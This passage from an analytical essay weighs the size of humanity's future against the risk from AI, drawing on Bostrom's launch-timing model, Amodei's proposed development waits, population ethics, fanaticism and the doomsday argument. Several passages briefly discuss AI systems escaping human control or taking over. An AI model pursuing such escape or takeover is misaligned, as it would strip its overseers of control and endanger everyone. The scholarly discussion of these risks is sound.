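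Nearly every published estimate of N is at least 10^14, and the verdict is the same at 10^14 as at 10^58. It changes if the demographers' projection of under 30 billion is right. Thorstad's totals for people who stay on Earth under continuing risk, 4 × 10^10 to 10^13 lives, also fall in the range where the verdict changes.

The formula can also give the break-even N for a particular risk from AI. If the chance of survival without AI is 80 per cent, a launch with a 50 per cent risk is worthwhile if N is below about 180 billion, and one with a 30 per cent risk is worthwhile if N is below about 770 billion. At a 10 per cent risk, launching is better at every N. If the chance of survival without AI is 99 per cent, a 10 per cent risk is acceptable only if N is below about 1.1 trillion.

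The range rises with the size of the benefit. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk in the 80 per cent column would be just 22 per cent at 3 × 10^10 future lives, so even the demographers' projection would be nearly large enough to settle the matter. Some readers of Bostrom's paper thought 1,400 years was arbitrary and that success could make lives vastly longer. If living people could expect a million years each, the range would be centred on about 8 × 10^13 lives, close to Newberry's estimate for humanity on Earth.

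### When to launch instead of whether

The 97 per cent figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Bostrom then considered waiting while researchers make AI safer. His basic timing model is much like Binder's, except that the main drawback of waiting is continued deaths from ordinary causes rather than the risk of another catastrophe.

Let m0 be the chance of dying each year before the launch, m1 the chance after a successful one, and k the proportion by which the AI risk falls each year. People alive now do best if the launch happens when the AI risk has fallen to

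(m0 − m1)/(m0 + k).

Bostrom set the annual death rate, m0, at 2.5 per cent to match 40 remaining years of life. That would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his figure of 170,000 a day. Someone with 40 years left has less than a one-in-40 chance of dying this year, because most of the risk comes in old age. The actual death rate is about 0.76 per cent a year, so his model makes short delays look more harmful than they are. The table compares both rates with Binder's threshold, which is based only on whether humanity survives, at a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year.

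| AI risk falls each year by | Launch at this risk, counting only humanity's survival | Counting the living, 2.5% die each year | Counting the living, 0.76% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 69% | 39% |
| 10% | 1% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 5% | 1% |

If the AI risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, people should wait about nine years using Bostrom's death rate, 21 using the actual one and 39 if only humanity's survival counts. The 21-year figure is probably too high, because the people alive now would age during the wait and die at a faster rate.

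One reader asked what would happen if living people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. Even at Bostrom's high death rate, that would allow at least four more years of waiting. A fairly small concern for the future can therefore delay the best date for superintelligence by years, although it wouldn't lead someone to give up superintelligence.

Bostrom found that the best delay before launch is usually no more than a few years. Long waits make sense if the risk starts very high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very fast, a long wait is unnecessary, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little. Discounting later years usually lengthens the best delay, but can shorten it if life after the launch would be much better than life now.

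In a more detailed version, safety improves fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He supposed a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown. On those assumptions, it is often best to build such a system quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before full deployment. He summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Tests could help set the length of the pause, with an earlier launch if the system keeps passing and a later one if it keeps failing. The case for this strategy depends on the assumed burst of progress, which concerns a system nobody has built yet.

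The best launch date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so by his measure that person loses almost nothing by waiting a year. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying within the year would gain from the wait only if it lowered the AI risk by almost ten percentage points. If policymakers gave extra weight to people who are old, ill or poor, they would favour an earlier launch.

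Bostrom also listed ways a pause could do harm. Development could move to less careful countries or into the military, or it could jump ahead after the pause because computers had kept improving. He thought the safest pause was one in which a leading developer used up some of its lead, since that would end by itself when a competitor caught up. In early 2026 he judged that any such lead was only a few months.

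### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a law that would slow AI development without stopping it, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November. He rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

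One part of the proposal is a waiting period during which developers could not use a new model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the next ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage, which suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a government agency extend this substantially. Developers could still release the model to the public, so the rule might delay medical benefits by less than the full period.

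At the other extreme, suppose a delay postpones all of AI's benefits by its full length. A one-year delay then means losing the 0.76 per cent of people who die in that time, so if only people alive now count, it has to cut the AI risk by about 0.76 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the future is so large that only humanity's survival matters, and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, it has to cut the AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points. For values of N in between, the required cut is an average of the two, weighted by the life-years at stake for each group.

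| Future lives (N) | Cut in AI risk needed for a one-year wait, in percentage points | Cut needed for 60 to 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.12 to 0.19 |
| 3 × 10^10 | 0.62 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| 10^11 | 0.45 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| 10^12 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| 10^13 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| 10^14 or more | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The true figures are slightly lower because some people would die each year even after a successful launch, and because those who die during the wait might have died in an AI catastrophe anyway.

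Whether the wait passes this test depends on how much safer it makes AI. If the AI risk is 10 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, a wait of 60 to 90 days removes about 0.16 to 0.25 percentage points, which is enough even if only people alive now count. If the risk is 5 per cent, the same wait removes half as much, which is too little if only people alive now count but more than enough if the future is very large. At 5 per cent risk, the break-even number is about 75 billion future lives, nearly three times the demographers' projection of 26 billion.

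Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait for its own models. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors, and that it has put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei called that delay of at least six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If all of AI's benefits arrived six weeks later, the delay would need to cut the risk from AI by 0.09 points to be worthwhile for people alive now, or by 0.01 points if a very large future is counted. A 14-day delay would need to cut it by about 0.03 or 0.004 points.

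Häggström thought a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If AI systems are six generations away from escaping human control, he calculated, six such waits would gain only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months. To be worthwhile, they would need to cut the risk by about 0.75 to 1.1 percentage points if only people alive now count, or 0.1 to 0.15 points if the future is very large. He believes the company should stop whether or not its competitors do. He assumes that AI will probably wipe people out on the present course, so waiting can only delay the catastrophe. In Bostrom's model, the reason to wait is that the risk falls in the meantime.

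The calculation applies when everyone waits. If only one company waits and its competitors don't, the world might get the benefits at almost the same time, so few people would die because of the wait. Safety could also improve only a little, or get worse if a less careful company took the lead.

### Verdicts that give future people no weight

Economists have compared AI's benefits and risks without relying on a large number of future lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagined a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and adds a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year. The planner should stop once a year of life is worth more than ten times a year's consumption, because 10 per cent more consumption is then no longer worth a 1 per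 cent chance of losing everything.

Jones started by valuing a year of life at about six times annual consumption. If the value of extra consumption falls fairly slowly as people get richer, this ratio takes 40 years to reach ten, the point at which the planner should stop, and by then the accumulated chance of extinction is 33 per cent. If it falls faster, so that doubling consumption halves the benefit of another 1 per cent, the planner should stop after four or five years, at a risk of about 4 per cent. Bostrom noted this sensitivity in his summary of Jones's results, and added that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does, so a planner who might gain centuries of life for everyone will accept risks that growth alone could not justify.

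In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones instead estimated how much spending would be worthwhile. American government agencies value preventing one expected death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of dying is worth $100,000 to a person, more than a year's output per person in the United States. If spending could remove a 1 per cent risk from AI entirely, this would justify devoting over 5 per cent of output a year to it for 20 years. Jones found that spending at least 1 per cent of output a year would usually be worthwhile, even with no weight on future generations. How much the spending would reduce the risk is as uncertain here as in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety.

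Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made a similar case about catastrophes in general in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, based on what living citizens would pay to lower their own risk of death, already justifies spending far more than governments do. They also thought a democratic government should not go as far as a strict longtermist would want, because citizens would not accept such large sacrifices for people in the distant future.

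If $1 billion of AI safety spending lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, as Greaves and MacAskill guess, N matters little to a government's decision. Assuming the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive now, the spending saves 82,000 of their lives in expectation, at about $12,000 each. An American government that counted only its own 340 million citizens would pay about $290,000 per life, far below the $10 million it would normally accept.

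AI safety faces a much stricter test when a donor compares it with bednets, which save a life for about $4,000. On the same guess, AI safety costs three times as much per life saved if only people alive now count. It becomes the better choice once the donor also counts about 17 billion future lives, which is fewer than the 26 billion that Geruso and Spears project even if fertility stays low.

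## Which views of value and of risk give the number its full weight?

Greaves and MacAskill's guess implies that a donor should prefer AI safety to bednets if they count 17 billion or more future people, but not if they count only people alive today. Estimating N can't settle whom the donor should count, because N is only a number of lives. How much weight N deserves depends on what makes one outcome better than another, and on whether a tiny chance of an enormous good should outweigh a smaller, certain good.

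### Does an extra good life make the world better?

The total view gives the number of future lives its full weight, so the loss from extinction grows in proportion to N. The best reason to accept this view is that the value of a happy life doesn't seem to depend on who else exists. Nobody deciding whether to have a child would first ask how many people live in a distant galaxy. The main difficulty is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which could become a practical problem in futures with digital minds. If well-being is a number, ten billion people at 100 have a total of 10^12, while 10^15 people at 0.01 have a total of 10^13. A civilisation that wanted the greatest total would create the 10^15 barely happy minds, and with computers this might take few resources.

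On a person-affecting view, N has no weight when the danger is extinction, because someone who never exists can't be worse off for not existing. Many people who find this convincing think that creating a happy person is neutral, but that is hard to state consistently. Suppose a couple could have a child with a well-being of 50 or, if the mother takes a vitamin, the same child with a well-being of 80. If each outcome is exactly as good as having no child, the two must be equally good, yet 80 is plainly better for the child.

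One way to avoid giving the number its full weight is to say that outcomes with different people in them can't be compared. Greaves and MacAskill find this implausible because it gives no guidance on most large decisions. For example, nearly all the expected damage from climate change will fall on people who are not yet born, and any policy against it changes which people are born.

Critical-level views value a life by how far its welfare is above or below a threshold. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because lives barely worth living fall below the threshold. If the average future life has a welfare of 100 and the threshold is 20, N lives count as 0.8 × N, a small change when estimates of N differ by factors of billions. But if the average were 10, lives would count as −10 on average, and a future of 10^16 people who were all glad to be alive would be worse than extinction. Adding many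 mildly happy people could also be worse than adding a few in agony.

On the average view, an outcome is better the higher the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. If future lives have a well-being of 1 and the 120 billion people so far averaged 0.5, another 26 billion lives would raise the average to 0.59, and 10^14 lives would raise it to 0.999. Increasing N further would make almost no difference, and if future lives were no better than past ones, survival would add nothing. The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion too, but it implies that in a world where everyone is in agony, adding people in slightly less agony is an improvement. Parfit objected that, on this view, whether to have a child today could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

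Variable-value views are a compromise on which each added life counts for a little less than the one before. For example, n good lives might be worth n × C/(C + n), which is close to n when n is much smaller than C and never exceeds C. The table compares the views for lives of equal quality, with C set at 10^12 and the critical level at a fifth of the value of an average life.

| View | N = 2.6 × 10^10 | N = 10^14 | N = 10^58 |
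|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2.6 × 10^10 | 10^14 | 10^58 |
| Critical-level | 2.1 × 10^10 | 8 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^57 |
| Variable-value | 2.5 × 10^10 | 9.9 × 10^11 | 10^12 |
| Person-affecting, for extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Variable-value views agree with common sense about both small and enormous populations, but they have trouble with suffering. If each additional miserable life also counts for less and less, then in a large enough world another million people in agony would hardly matter. If miserable lives keep their full weight, a large enough future is bad even when nearly everyone is happy. Suppose the good lives can be worth at most 10^12 in total. In a population of 10^16 where one person in a thousand is as badly off as the others are well off, the bad lives are worth −10^13, which outweighs the good ones.

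### Can the AI case do without the total view?

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction may depend on the total view or something like it. They argue that the case for AI safety does not, because an AI takeover could leave a future as populous as the one it replaced, and almost every view implies that it is better for a fixed number of people to have better lives. Even if the average future life were bad, so that preventing extinction did harm, making a long AI-run future less miserable would still do good.

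This argument works on a "wide" person-affecting view, which pairs each member of the smaller population with a member of the larger one and compares how well the two fare. N then has weight up to the size of the smaller population. If humans would have filled the Solar System with 10^27 people and an AI fills it with 10^30 minds, there are 10^27 pairs to compare.

The argument fails if the AI kills everyone and its workers are not conscious, because the smaller population is then zero and only the deaths of living people count. On the total view, unconscious successors make a takeover as bad as extinction, whereas on a person-affecting view they remove nearly all the reason to care about what happens afterwards.

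### What if later lives count for less?

Economists often give less weight to later benefits. Some of their reasons don't depend on the worth of future people. For example, an extra $100 will mean less to people who are richer, and a benefit planned for the year 2500 may never arrive. Pure time preference, however, gives a life less weight merely because it comes later.

Suppose 130 million people are born every year for ever, slightly fewer than now, and each year's births count for 1 per cent less than the year before. The total is

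130 million × (1/1.01 + 1/1.01^2 + 1/1.01^3 + …) = 130 million/0.01 = 13 billion lives.

The answer is the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, because about 63 per cent of the value falls in the first century and everything after the first thousand years is worth only about 620,000 lives.

Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument. With 13 billion discounted future lives and 8.2 billion people alive now, $100 spent on AI safety would save about 0.021 lives, slightly fewer than the 0.025 that bednets save. If the rate were below about 0.77 per cent a year, AI safety would save more lives than bednets.

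The limit of 13 billion also assumes that births stay steady. If people filled the Solar System in 1,600 years, the lives after that would be worth about 2 × 10^12 present lives at a discount rate of 1 per cent, so even a 1 per cent chance of this expansion would put AI safety ahead. At 2 per cent, the later lives would be worth only about 130,000. Whether a discount rate makes the size of the future irrelevant therefore depends on whether the population grows more slowly than the weights on future lives shrink.

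The main objection to pure time preference is that the date of a harm seems irrelevant to how bad it is, since pain hurts as much in one century as in another. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, a Roman 2,000 years ago should have thought one death in his own time as bad as about 440 million deaths today. Greaves and MacAskill report that moral philosophers almost universally favour a zero rate, and that 38 per cent of economists in a survey of discounting specialists did too.

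People who defend discounting often worry that without it, each generation would have to give up almost everything for later ones. A limit on how much morality can demand would solve that problem without making later people matter less. Others say we may care more about our contemporaries, as we do about our families. But if a living person counted 100 times as much as any future one, 10^14 future lives would still weigh as much as 10^12 living people. To make the number of future lives unimportant, the weights would have to keep shrinking over time, and partiality to our own generation doesn't explain why they should.

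### Should a tiny chance of a vast future win?

Many people are unsure which view of value is right. Someone who gives the total view a 1 per cent chance of being true could multiply N by 0.01, but that only reduces 10^58 to 10^56. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that anyone who handles moral uncertainty this way, and gives any credence to a theory that favours extreme long shots, must favour them too.

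In Greaves and MacAskill's example of such a long shot, you can save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many. But if you take it, the thousand will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if, for any certain good and any probability above zero, there is some prize large enough to make a gamble on it better than the certain good. Expected value theory is fanatical whenever value has no upper limit.

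Fanaticism leaves people open to exploitation. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal 10^18 extra days of happy life, by magic, in return for his wallet. Even if Pascal gives the mugger only a 10^-16 chance of delivering, the offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger appeals to future lives instead. He asks for £2 to buy a pint and claims that the money could decide whether a vaccine prevents a plague that would end humanity. Pascal puts the chance at one in a billion times one in a million, or 10^-15. With 10^16 future lives at stake, giving him the £2 saves ten lives in expectation.

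Every alternative to fanaticism has its own drawback. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance by a tenth of a per cent, so each one seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, your chance of getting anything is below 10^-21.

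To avoid this ending, you have to either refuse one of the trades, even though its prize could be made as large as you like, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas set the second option aside and find that refusing a trade also has strange consequences.

The most natural reason to refuse is that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point extra years or lives add almost nothing. But then the importance of helping people now depends on how close the universe already is to the limit. Ending extreme poverty for hundreds of millions of people would hardly matter if enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago. This is Parfit's point about ancient Egypt, which also counts against variable-value views. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends this kind of argument for fanaticism against objections from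 the philosophers Russell and Goodsell.

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) also argues that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. Wilkinson adds that giving up the total view doesn't remove the problem. On the average view, for instance, one person with an enormously long and happy life could raise the average without limit.

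The strongest reason to reject fanaticism may be what it implies about infinity. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* concludes that a fanatic should in practice spend all their effort pursuing tiny probabilities of infinite value. If so, fanaticism isn't a good foundation for using N, because a fanatic would have little reason to care whether the future holds 10^14 or 10^58 lives. Either number would be negligible beside the smallest chance of infinitely many.

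### Ignoring small chances and avoiding risk

The philosophers Nick Smith and Bradley Monton have argued that we may ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Smith argues that nobody can assign exact probabilities to everything, so any usable rule has to allow some rounding. Wilkinson replies that if we may round a probability of ε down to zero, the same tolerance should let us round down 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually every probability. Monton argues that a person lives only once and won't face enough long shots for the wins to make up for the losses. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so between them some long shots will pay off. This reply is weaker for extinction, because everyone who works on AI safety is betting on the same outcome, and if extinction happens, all their bets fail.

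It is also hard to say which probabilities are small enough to ignore. The naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, and the mathematician Condorcet suggested one in 144,768. What any such threshold excludes depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. If you hold one of a million lottery tickets, and each ticket wins a different good prize, your chance of winning any particular prize is below both thresholds, although you are certain to win one.

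A better version, called tail discounting, ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes. But whatever the threshold, a huge prize with a probability just below it counts for less than a tiny prize with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any exact procedure of this kind leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences.

Risk aversion can do more than reduce the weight of N. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) considers a long happy future of 10^19 life-years, with a probability of one in 100,000, and an equally large miserable one, with a probability of one in ten million. Lowering the risk of extinction makes both more likely in the same proportion. Doing so has positive expected value because the happy future is 100 times as likely.

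A common rule for risk aversion replaces the chance p of doing at least as well as a given outcome with a smaller number, such as p^2. The happy future's chance of 10^-5 then counts as 10^-10. The chance of avoiding the miserable future falls from 1 − 10^-7 to about 1 − 2 × 10^-7, which doubles the miserable future's weight to about 2 × 10^-7. The miserable future now has about 2,000 times the weight of the happy one, so preventing extinction makes matters worse under this rule.

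If p^2 is replaced with p^k, the verdict changes when k is about 1.4. Pettigrew thinks most people would allow someone to take 30 units of a good for certain over a 50 per cent chance of 100. Under this rule, that choice requires k to be above about 1.7, so a fairly ordinary dislike of risk is enough to change the verdict. He presents the result as a challenge to longtermism and does not recommend hastening extinction.

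Greaves and MacAskill claim that risk aversion strengthens their case, because reducing the risk of catastrophe is a kind of insurance. Whether it does depends on which outcome is worst. If it is extinction, a cautious person should give up more to avoid it, but if it is a long future full of suffering, caution could favour extinction. Work to prevent an AI takeover that would cause such suffering is attractive either way.

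Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value every time. The argument is persuasive for choices like funding hospitals, where good and bad luck average out, but humanity can go extinct only once, so that loss can't be averaged out over many cases.

Some philosophers don't think one has to choose. *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, a forum post about Tarsney's later work, describes a view called permissivism, on which a tiny chance of a vast good is neither better nor worse than a modest good that is certain, so either choice is reasonable. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues that people can set decision theory aside when it leads to paradox, because they have managed without it for most of history. Either position would let someone prefer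 bednets without saying which of the devil's trades they would refuse.

### Does the AI case depend on tiny probabilities?

The experts whom Greaves and MacAskill cite put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at between 1 and 10 per cent, which is too high to treat as zero. But the decision also depends on how likely an action is to prevent the catastrophe, and how likely humanity is to have a vast future if it survives.

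The table multiplies these probabilities together. It uses the same invented beliefs as before: a 60 per cent chance that survivors last a million years on Earth, 10 per cent that they fill the Solar System, and 0.01 per cent that they fill the Milky Way. The spending rows assume that $1 billion averts one catastrophe in 100.

| Action | Chance it averts a catastrophe | … and people last a million years on Earth | … and fill the Solar System | … and fill the Milky Way |
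|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society removes a 1% risk | 10^-2 | 6 × 10^-3 | 10^-3 | 10^-6 |
| $1 billion, if the risk is 1% | 10^-4 | 6 × 10^-5 | 10^-5 | 10^-8 |
| $1 billion, if the risk is 0.1% | 10^-5 | 6 × 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 10^-9 |
| $10,000, if the risk is 0.1% | 10^-10 | 6 × 10^-11 | 10^-11 | 10^-14 |

*Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that people routinely act on risks of one in a million. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that this is the risk of dying in a 35-mile cycle ride or a 500-mile drive, and nobody calls wearing a helmet or a seat belt fanatical. By that standard, a society deciding whether to accept a 1 per cent risk from AI isn't relying on a tiny probability, even if it counts future lives across the Milky Way. A government that spends $1 billion can still count future lives on Earth. For a private donor who gives $10,000, the probability is far below one in a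 million in every column.

The donor's position depends on whether we consider one gift alone or everyone's gifts together. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism. She compares donors to people with many weak defences against an asteroid. Suppose they have 100,000 interceptors, each with a one in 20,000 chance of stopping it. Someone who judged each interceptor separately and ignored every chance below one in 10,000 would launch none, although launching them all would have a more than 99 per cent chance of stopping the asteroid.

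A commenter on a forum summary of Kosonen's paper objected that a utilitarian should compare only the options one person has, and that no single donor controls what the others do. The objection does not apply to a government that controls all the interceptors.

Ignoring small chances reduces N. If the society in the top row of the table ignored every chance below Condorcet's one in 144,768, it would exclude the Milky Way, and the expected number of lives would fall from 10^32 to about 10^26. Removing the 1 per cent risk would still save an expected 10^24 lives. If the society also excluded the Solar System, removing the risk would still save an expected 6 × 10^11 lives, over 70 times the number of people alive today.

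The largest values of N can therefore depend on small probabilities even when the case for AI safety does not. Kosonen calculated that giving to AI safety would do more good than giving to bednets if humanity lasted only another 265 years, with a population of 11 billion. That result doesn't depend on space settlement or digital minds, but it does depend on a guess that $1 billion would avert one catastrophe in 100, and on a willingness to act on one person's small share of a collective effort.

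## Are there general reasons to think the estimates are too high?

Some arguments against a very large N apply however it was derived. They appeal to our place in the order of births, to how unlikely it is that we would have so much influence, or to the errors that come with rough estimates.

### The doomsday argument

If your place in the birth order of everyone who will ever live is random, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are not in the first 5 per cent. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so there is a 95 per cent chance that the total number of people who will ever live is below 20 times that, or 2 × 10^12. N would then be below 1.9 × 10^12, about a fiftieth of Newberry's figure for the Earth. Brandon Carter, John Leslie and Richard Gott developed versions of this "doomsday argument" in the 1980s and 1990s.

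The limit is higher if one counts years instead of births. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so if our position in the species' lifespan is random, there is a 95 per cent chance that it has less than 3.8 million years left. At ten billion people a century, that allows 3.8 × 10^14 lives, 200 times the limit based on births.

Carter and Leslie's version starts from what we already believe about the future. In an example from Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* (2019), either 100 billion or 100 trillion people will ever live, and you begin 95 per cent confident in the larger number. Your place in the order of births is 1,000 times less likely if 1,000 times as many people will ever live. The odds in favour of the larger number therefore fall from 19:1 to 0.019:1, and you should be 98 per cent confident in the smaller one.

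This reasoning divides the probability of each future by the number of people in it, then rescales the results to add up to one. The invented beliefs used earlier, with a 30 per cent chance of population decline and a 0.01 per cent chance of filling the Milky Way, gave an expected 10^32 lives. After this adjustment, the probability of population decline rises to 99.7 per cent and the expected number of lives falls to about 3 × 10^11.

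One of Newberry's three replies uses the self-indication assumption, on which you should reason as if you were a random draw from all *possible* people. A world with 1,000 times as many people is then 1,000 times as likely to contain you, which exactly cancels the shift from the doomsday argument. The assumption has an awkward consequence. In Bostrom's example, one theory of physics implies a trillion times as many observers as another, and a philosopher tells physicists not to bother with a cheap experiment to decide between them, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true.

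The assumption also favours universes in which many civilisations reach our stage. Since we see no sign of other civilisations, the more of them that reach our stage, the more must fail before they spread through space. Someone who uses the assumption to answer the doomsday argument may therefore have to accept a lower chance that humanity will settle the galaxy.

Newberry also pointed out that the argument implies an infinite expected number of people. On Gott's version, the chance that the total exceeds x times the births so far is 1/x, so each tenfold increase in the largest possible total adds about 230 billion lives to the expected number. It is infinite only if there is no largest possible total. If the largest possible total is Bostrom's 10^58, which is 47 tenfold increases above the births so far, the expected number is only about 10^13, a tenth of Newberry's figure for the Earth.

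His remaining reply was that the argument only sets a prior, the probabilities one starts with before looking at the evidence. This is a fair answer to Gott, who used only our position. It works less well against Carter and Leslie, because the 95 per cent in the example already includes the other evidence. To undo the shift against a total of 10^30, new evidence would have to favour that total over 100 billion by a factor of 10^19.

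Philosophers still disagree about the self-indication assumption, and this limits how far the doomsday argument can lower the expected number of future lives. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the argument works, but would expect 10^32 lives if it fails, should still expect 10^31.

### Could we really have that much influence?

If the future could hold 10^30 people and whether they live depends on what happens this century, there are about 10^20 future lives at stake for each person alive today. Almost nobody else in such a history could have as much influence.

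MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, turned this into a calculation. He defined a time's influence as the expected good that a given amount of resources could do if spent directly then instead of invested. He argued that, before looking at any evidence, you should treat your rank in influence as random, just as your chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If 10^24 people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in 10^18. If 10^14 are still to come, it is one in 100 million.

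Very improbable things happen whenever someone shuffles a pack of cards, since any particular order has a probability of about 10^-68. But if the cards came out in perfect order, you would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks that people who seem to live at the most important time in history should also suspect their own reasoning. Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin in ancient China, similarly called the chance to unify the country "the one moment in 10,000 ages". To raise the probability that we live at the most important time from one in 100 million to one in ten, the evidence would have to favour the claim by a factor of about ten million. A well-run medical trial that only just reaches statistical significance gives a factor of about three, and the case for our unique importance consists of informal arguments.

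Mogensen (2022) replied in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill assumed the vast future would happen, whereas people who call this century decisive usually do so because humanity might not survive it. Someone unsure about N should use the average of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 0.1 × 10^6/(7.7 × 10^9), or about one in 77,000. That is 13 orders of magnitude above MacAskill's 10^-18.

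The reply makes our influence less surprising, but it does little to support a large N, because nearly all of the one in 77,000 comes from the case where nobody comes after us. If our rank in influence is random, discovering that we are influential is evidence for a short future. Mogensen himself made this argument in the 2019 paper. Suppose that ten billion people live through the time of perils and have more influence than anyone else. They are 10 per cent of a total of 100 billion but only 0.01 per cent of 100 trillion, so finding yourself among them shifts the odds by a factor of 1,000, as birth order did. He argued that the self-indication assumption can't cancel this shift as well, because its support for larger populations is already cancelled by what we know about our place in space and time.

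His numbers seem to support the opposite conclusion. On his account, someone who knows where they are in history also knows that they are among the first 100 billion people. One in ten of those people lives during the time of perils, whether history then stops or continues to 100 trillion people. Learning that you live during the time of perils shouldn't favour either history, so if the self-indication assumption answers the doomsday argument, it appears to answer this one too.

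Facts about the present also raise MacAskill's tiny starting probability that we are among the million most influential people. We live on one planet, at a time of economic growth that can't last. At 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, the economy would grow to 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. MacAskill allowed that if there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential period is one of fast growth, there is a 10 per cent chance that it falls within the present 10,000-year period. About 10^12 people would live in that time, so the chance of being among the top million rises to about 10^-7. He regarded this as the strongest argument against his view, but noted that it doesn't favour this century over the next few.

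Ord suggested starting instead from the assumption that people who live early in history are more likely to be the most influential. MacAskill objected that we would then have expected the most influential people to have lived long ago. He added that influence has grown with knowledge, and that we should expect this to continue. An educated European in 1600, for example, believed that witches could summon storms and could have done little about existential risk. Mogensen answered that this growth would make us more influential than the 100 billion people before us, which is also improbable if people are ranked by influence at random.

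Mogensen was inclined to conclude that we have very little power over the long-run future. That would lower the reduction in risk in the formula rather than N, but it could shrink their product just as much. If the chance of controlling the fate of N people falls in proportion to 1/N, a larger future adds nothing to the value of our actions. Robin Hanson proposed such a penalty as an answer to Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that a strong enough penalty would make a person reject a real chance to help vast numbers of people, however strong the evidence.

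### What if we live in a simulation?

An advanced civilisation might run detailed simulations of its past, containing people with experiences like ours. If simulated people far outnumber the originals, we are probably simulated ourselves. Brian Tomasik uses this possibility to limit how much the size of the future can matter in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016). Most simulations would probably be short, because long ones need much more computing power. Work to improve the far future would then matter only if we live in the original world, while helping people and animals now would matter in a simulation too.

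Suppose that the next century or two on Earth contains an amount of experience E, and the far future contains N, in the same units. If civilisations like ours spend a fraction F of N on simulating planets at our stage, the chance that we are on an original planet is E/(E + F × N). Let T be how much more a unit of future experience matters, perhaps because it is more intense, and let D be a discount for how hard the far future is to influence. Work for the far future then does more good than work for the present by a factor of

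T × D × N/(E + F × N).

When F × N is much larger than E, N cancels and the factor is T × D/F. Tomasik guessed 10^4 for T, 10^-3 for D and 10^-6 for F.

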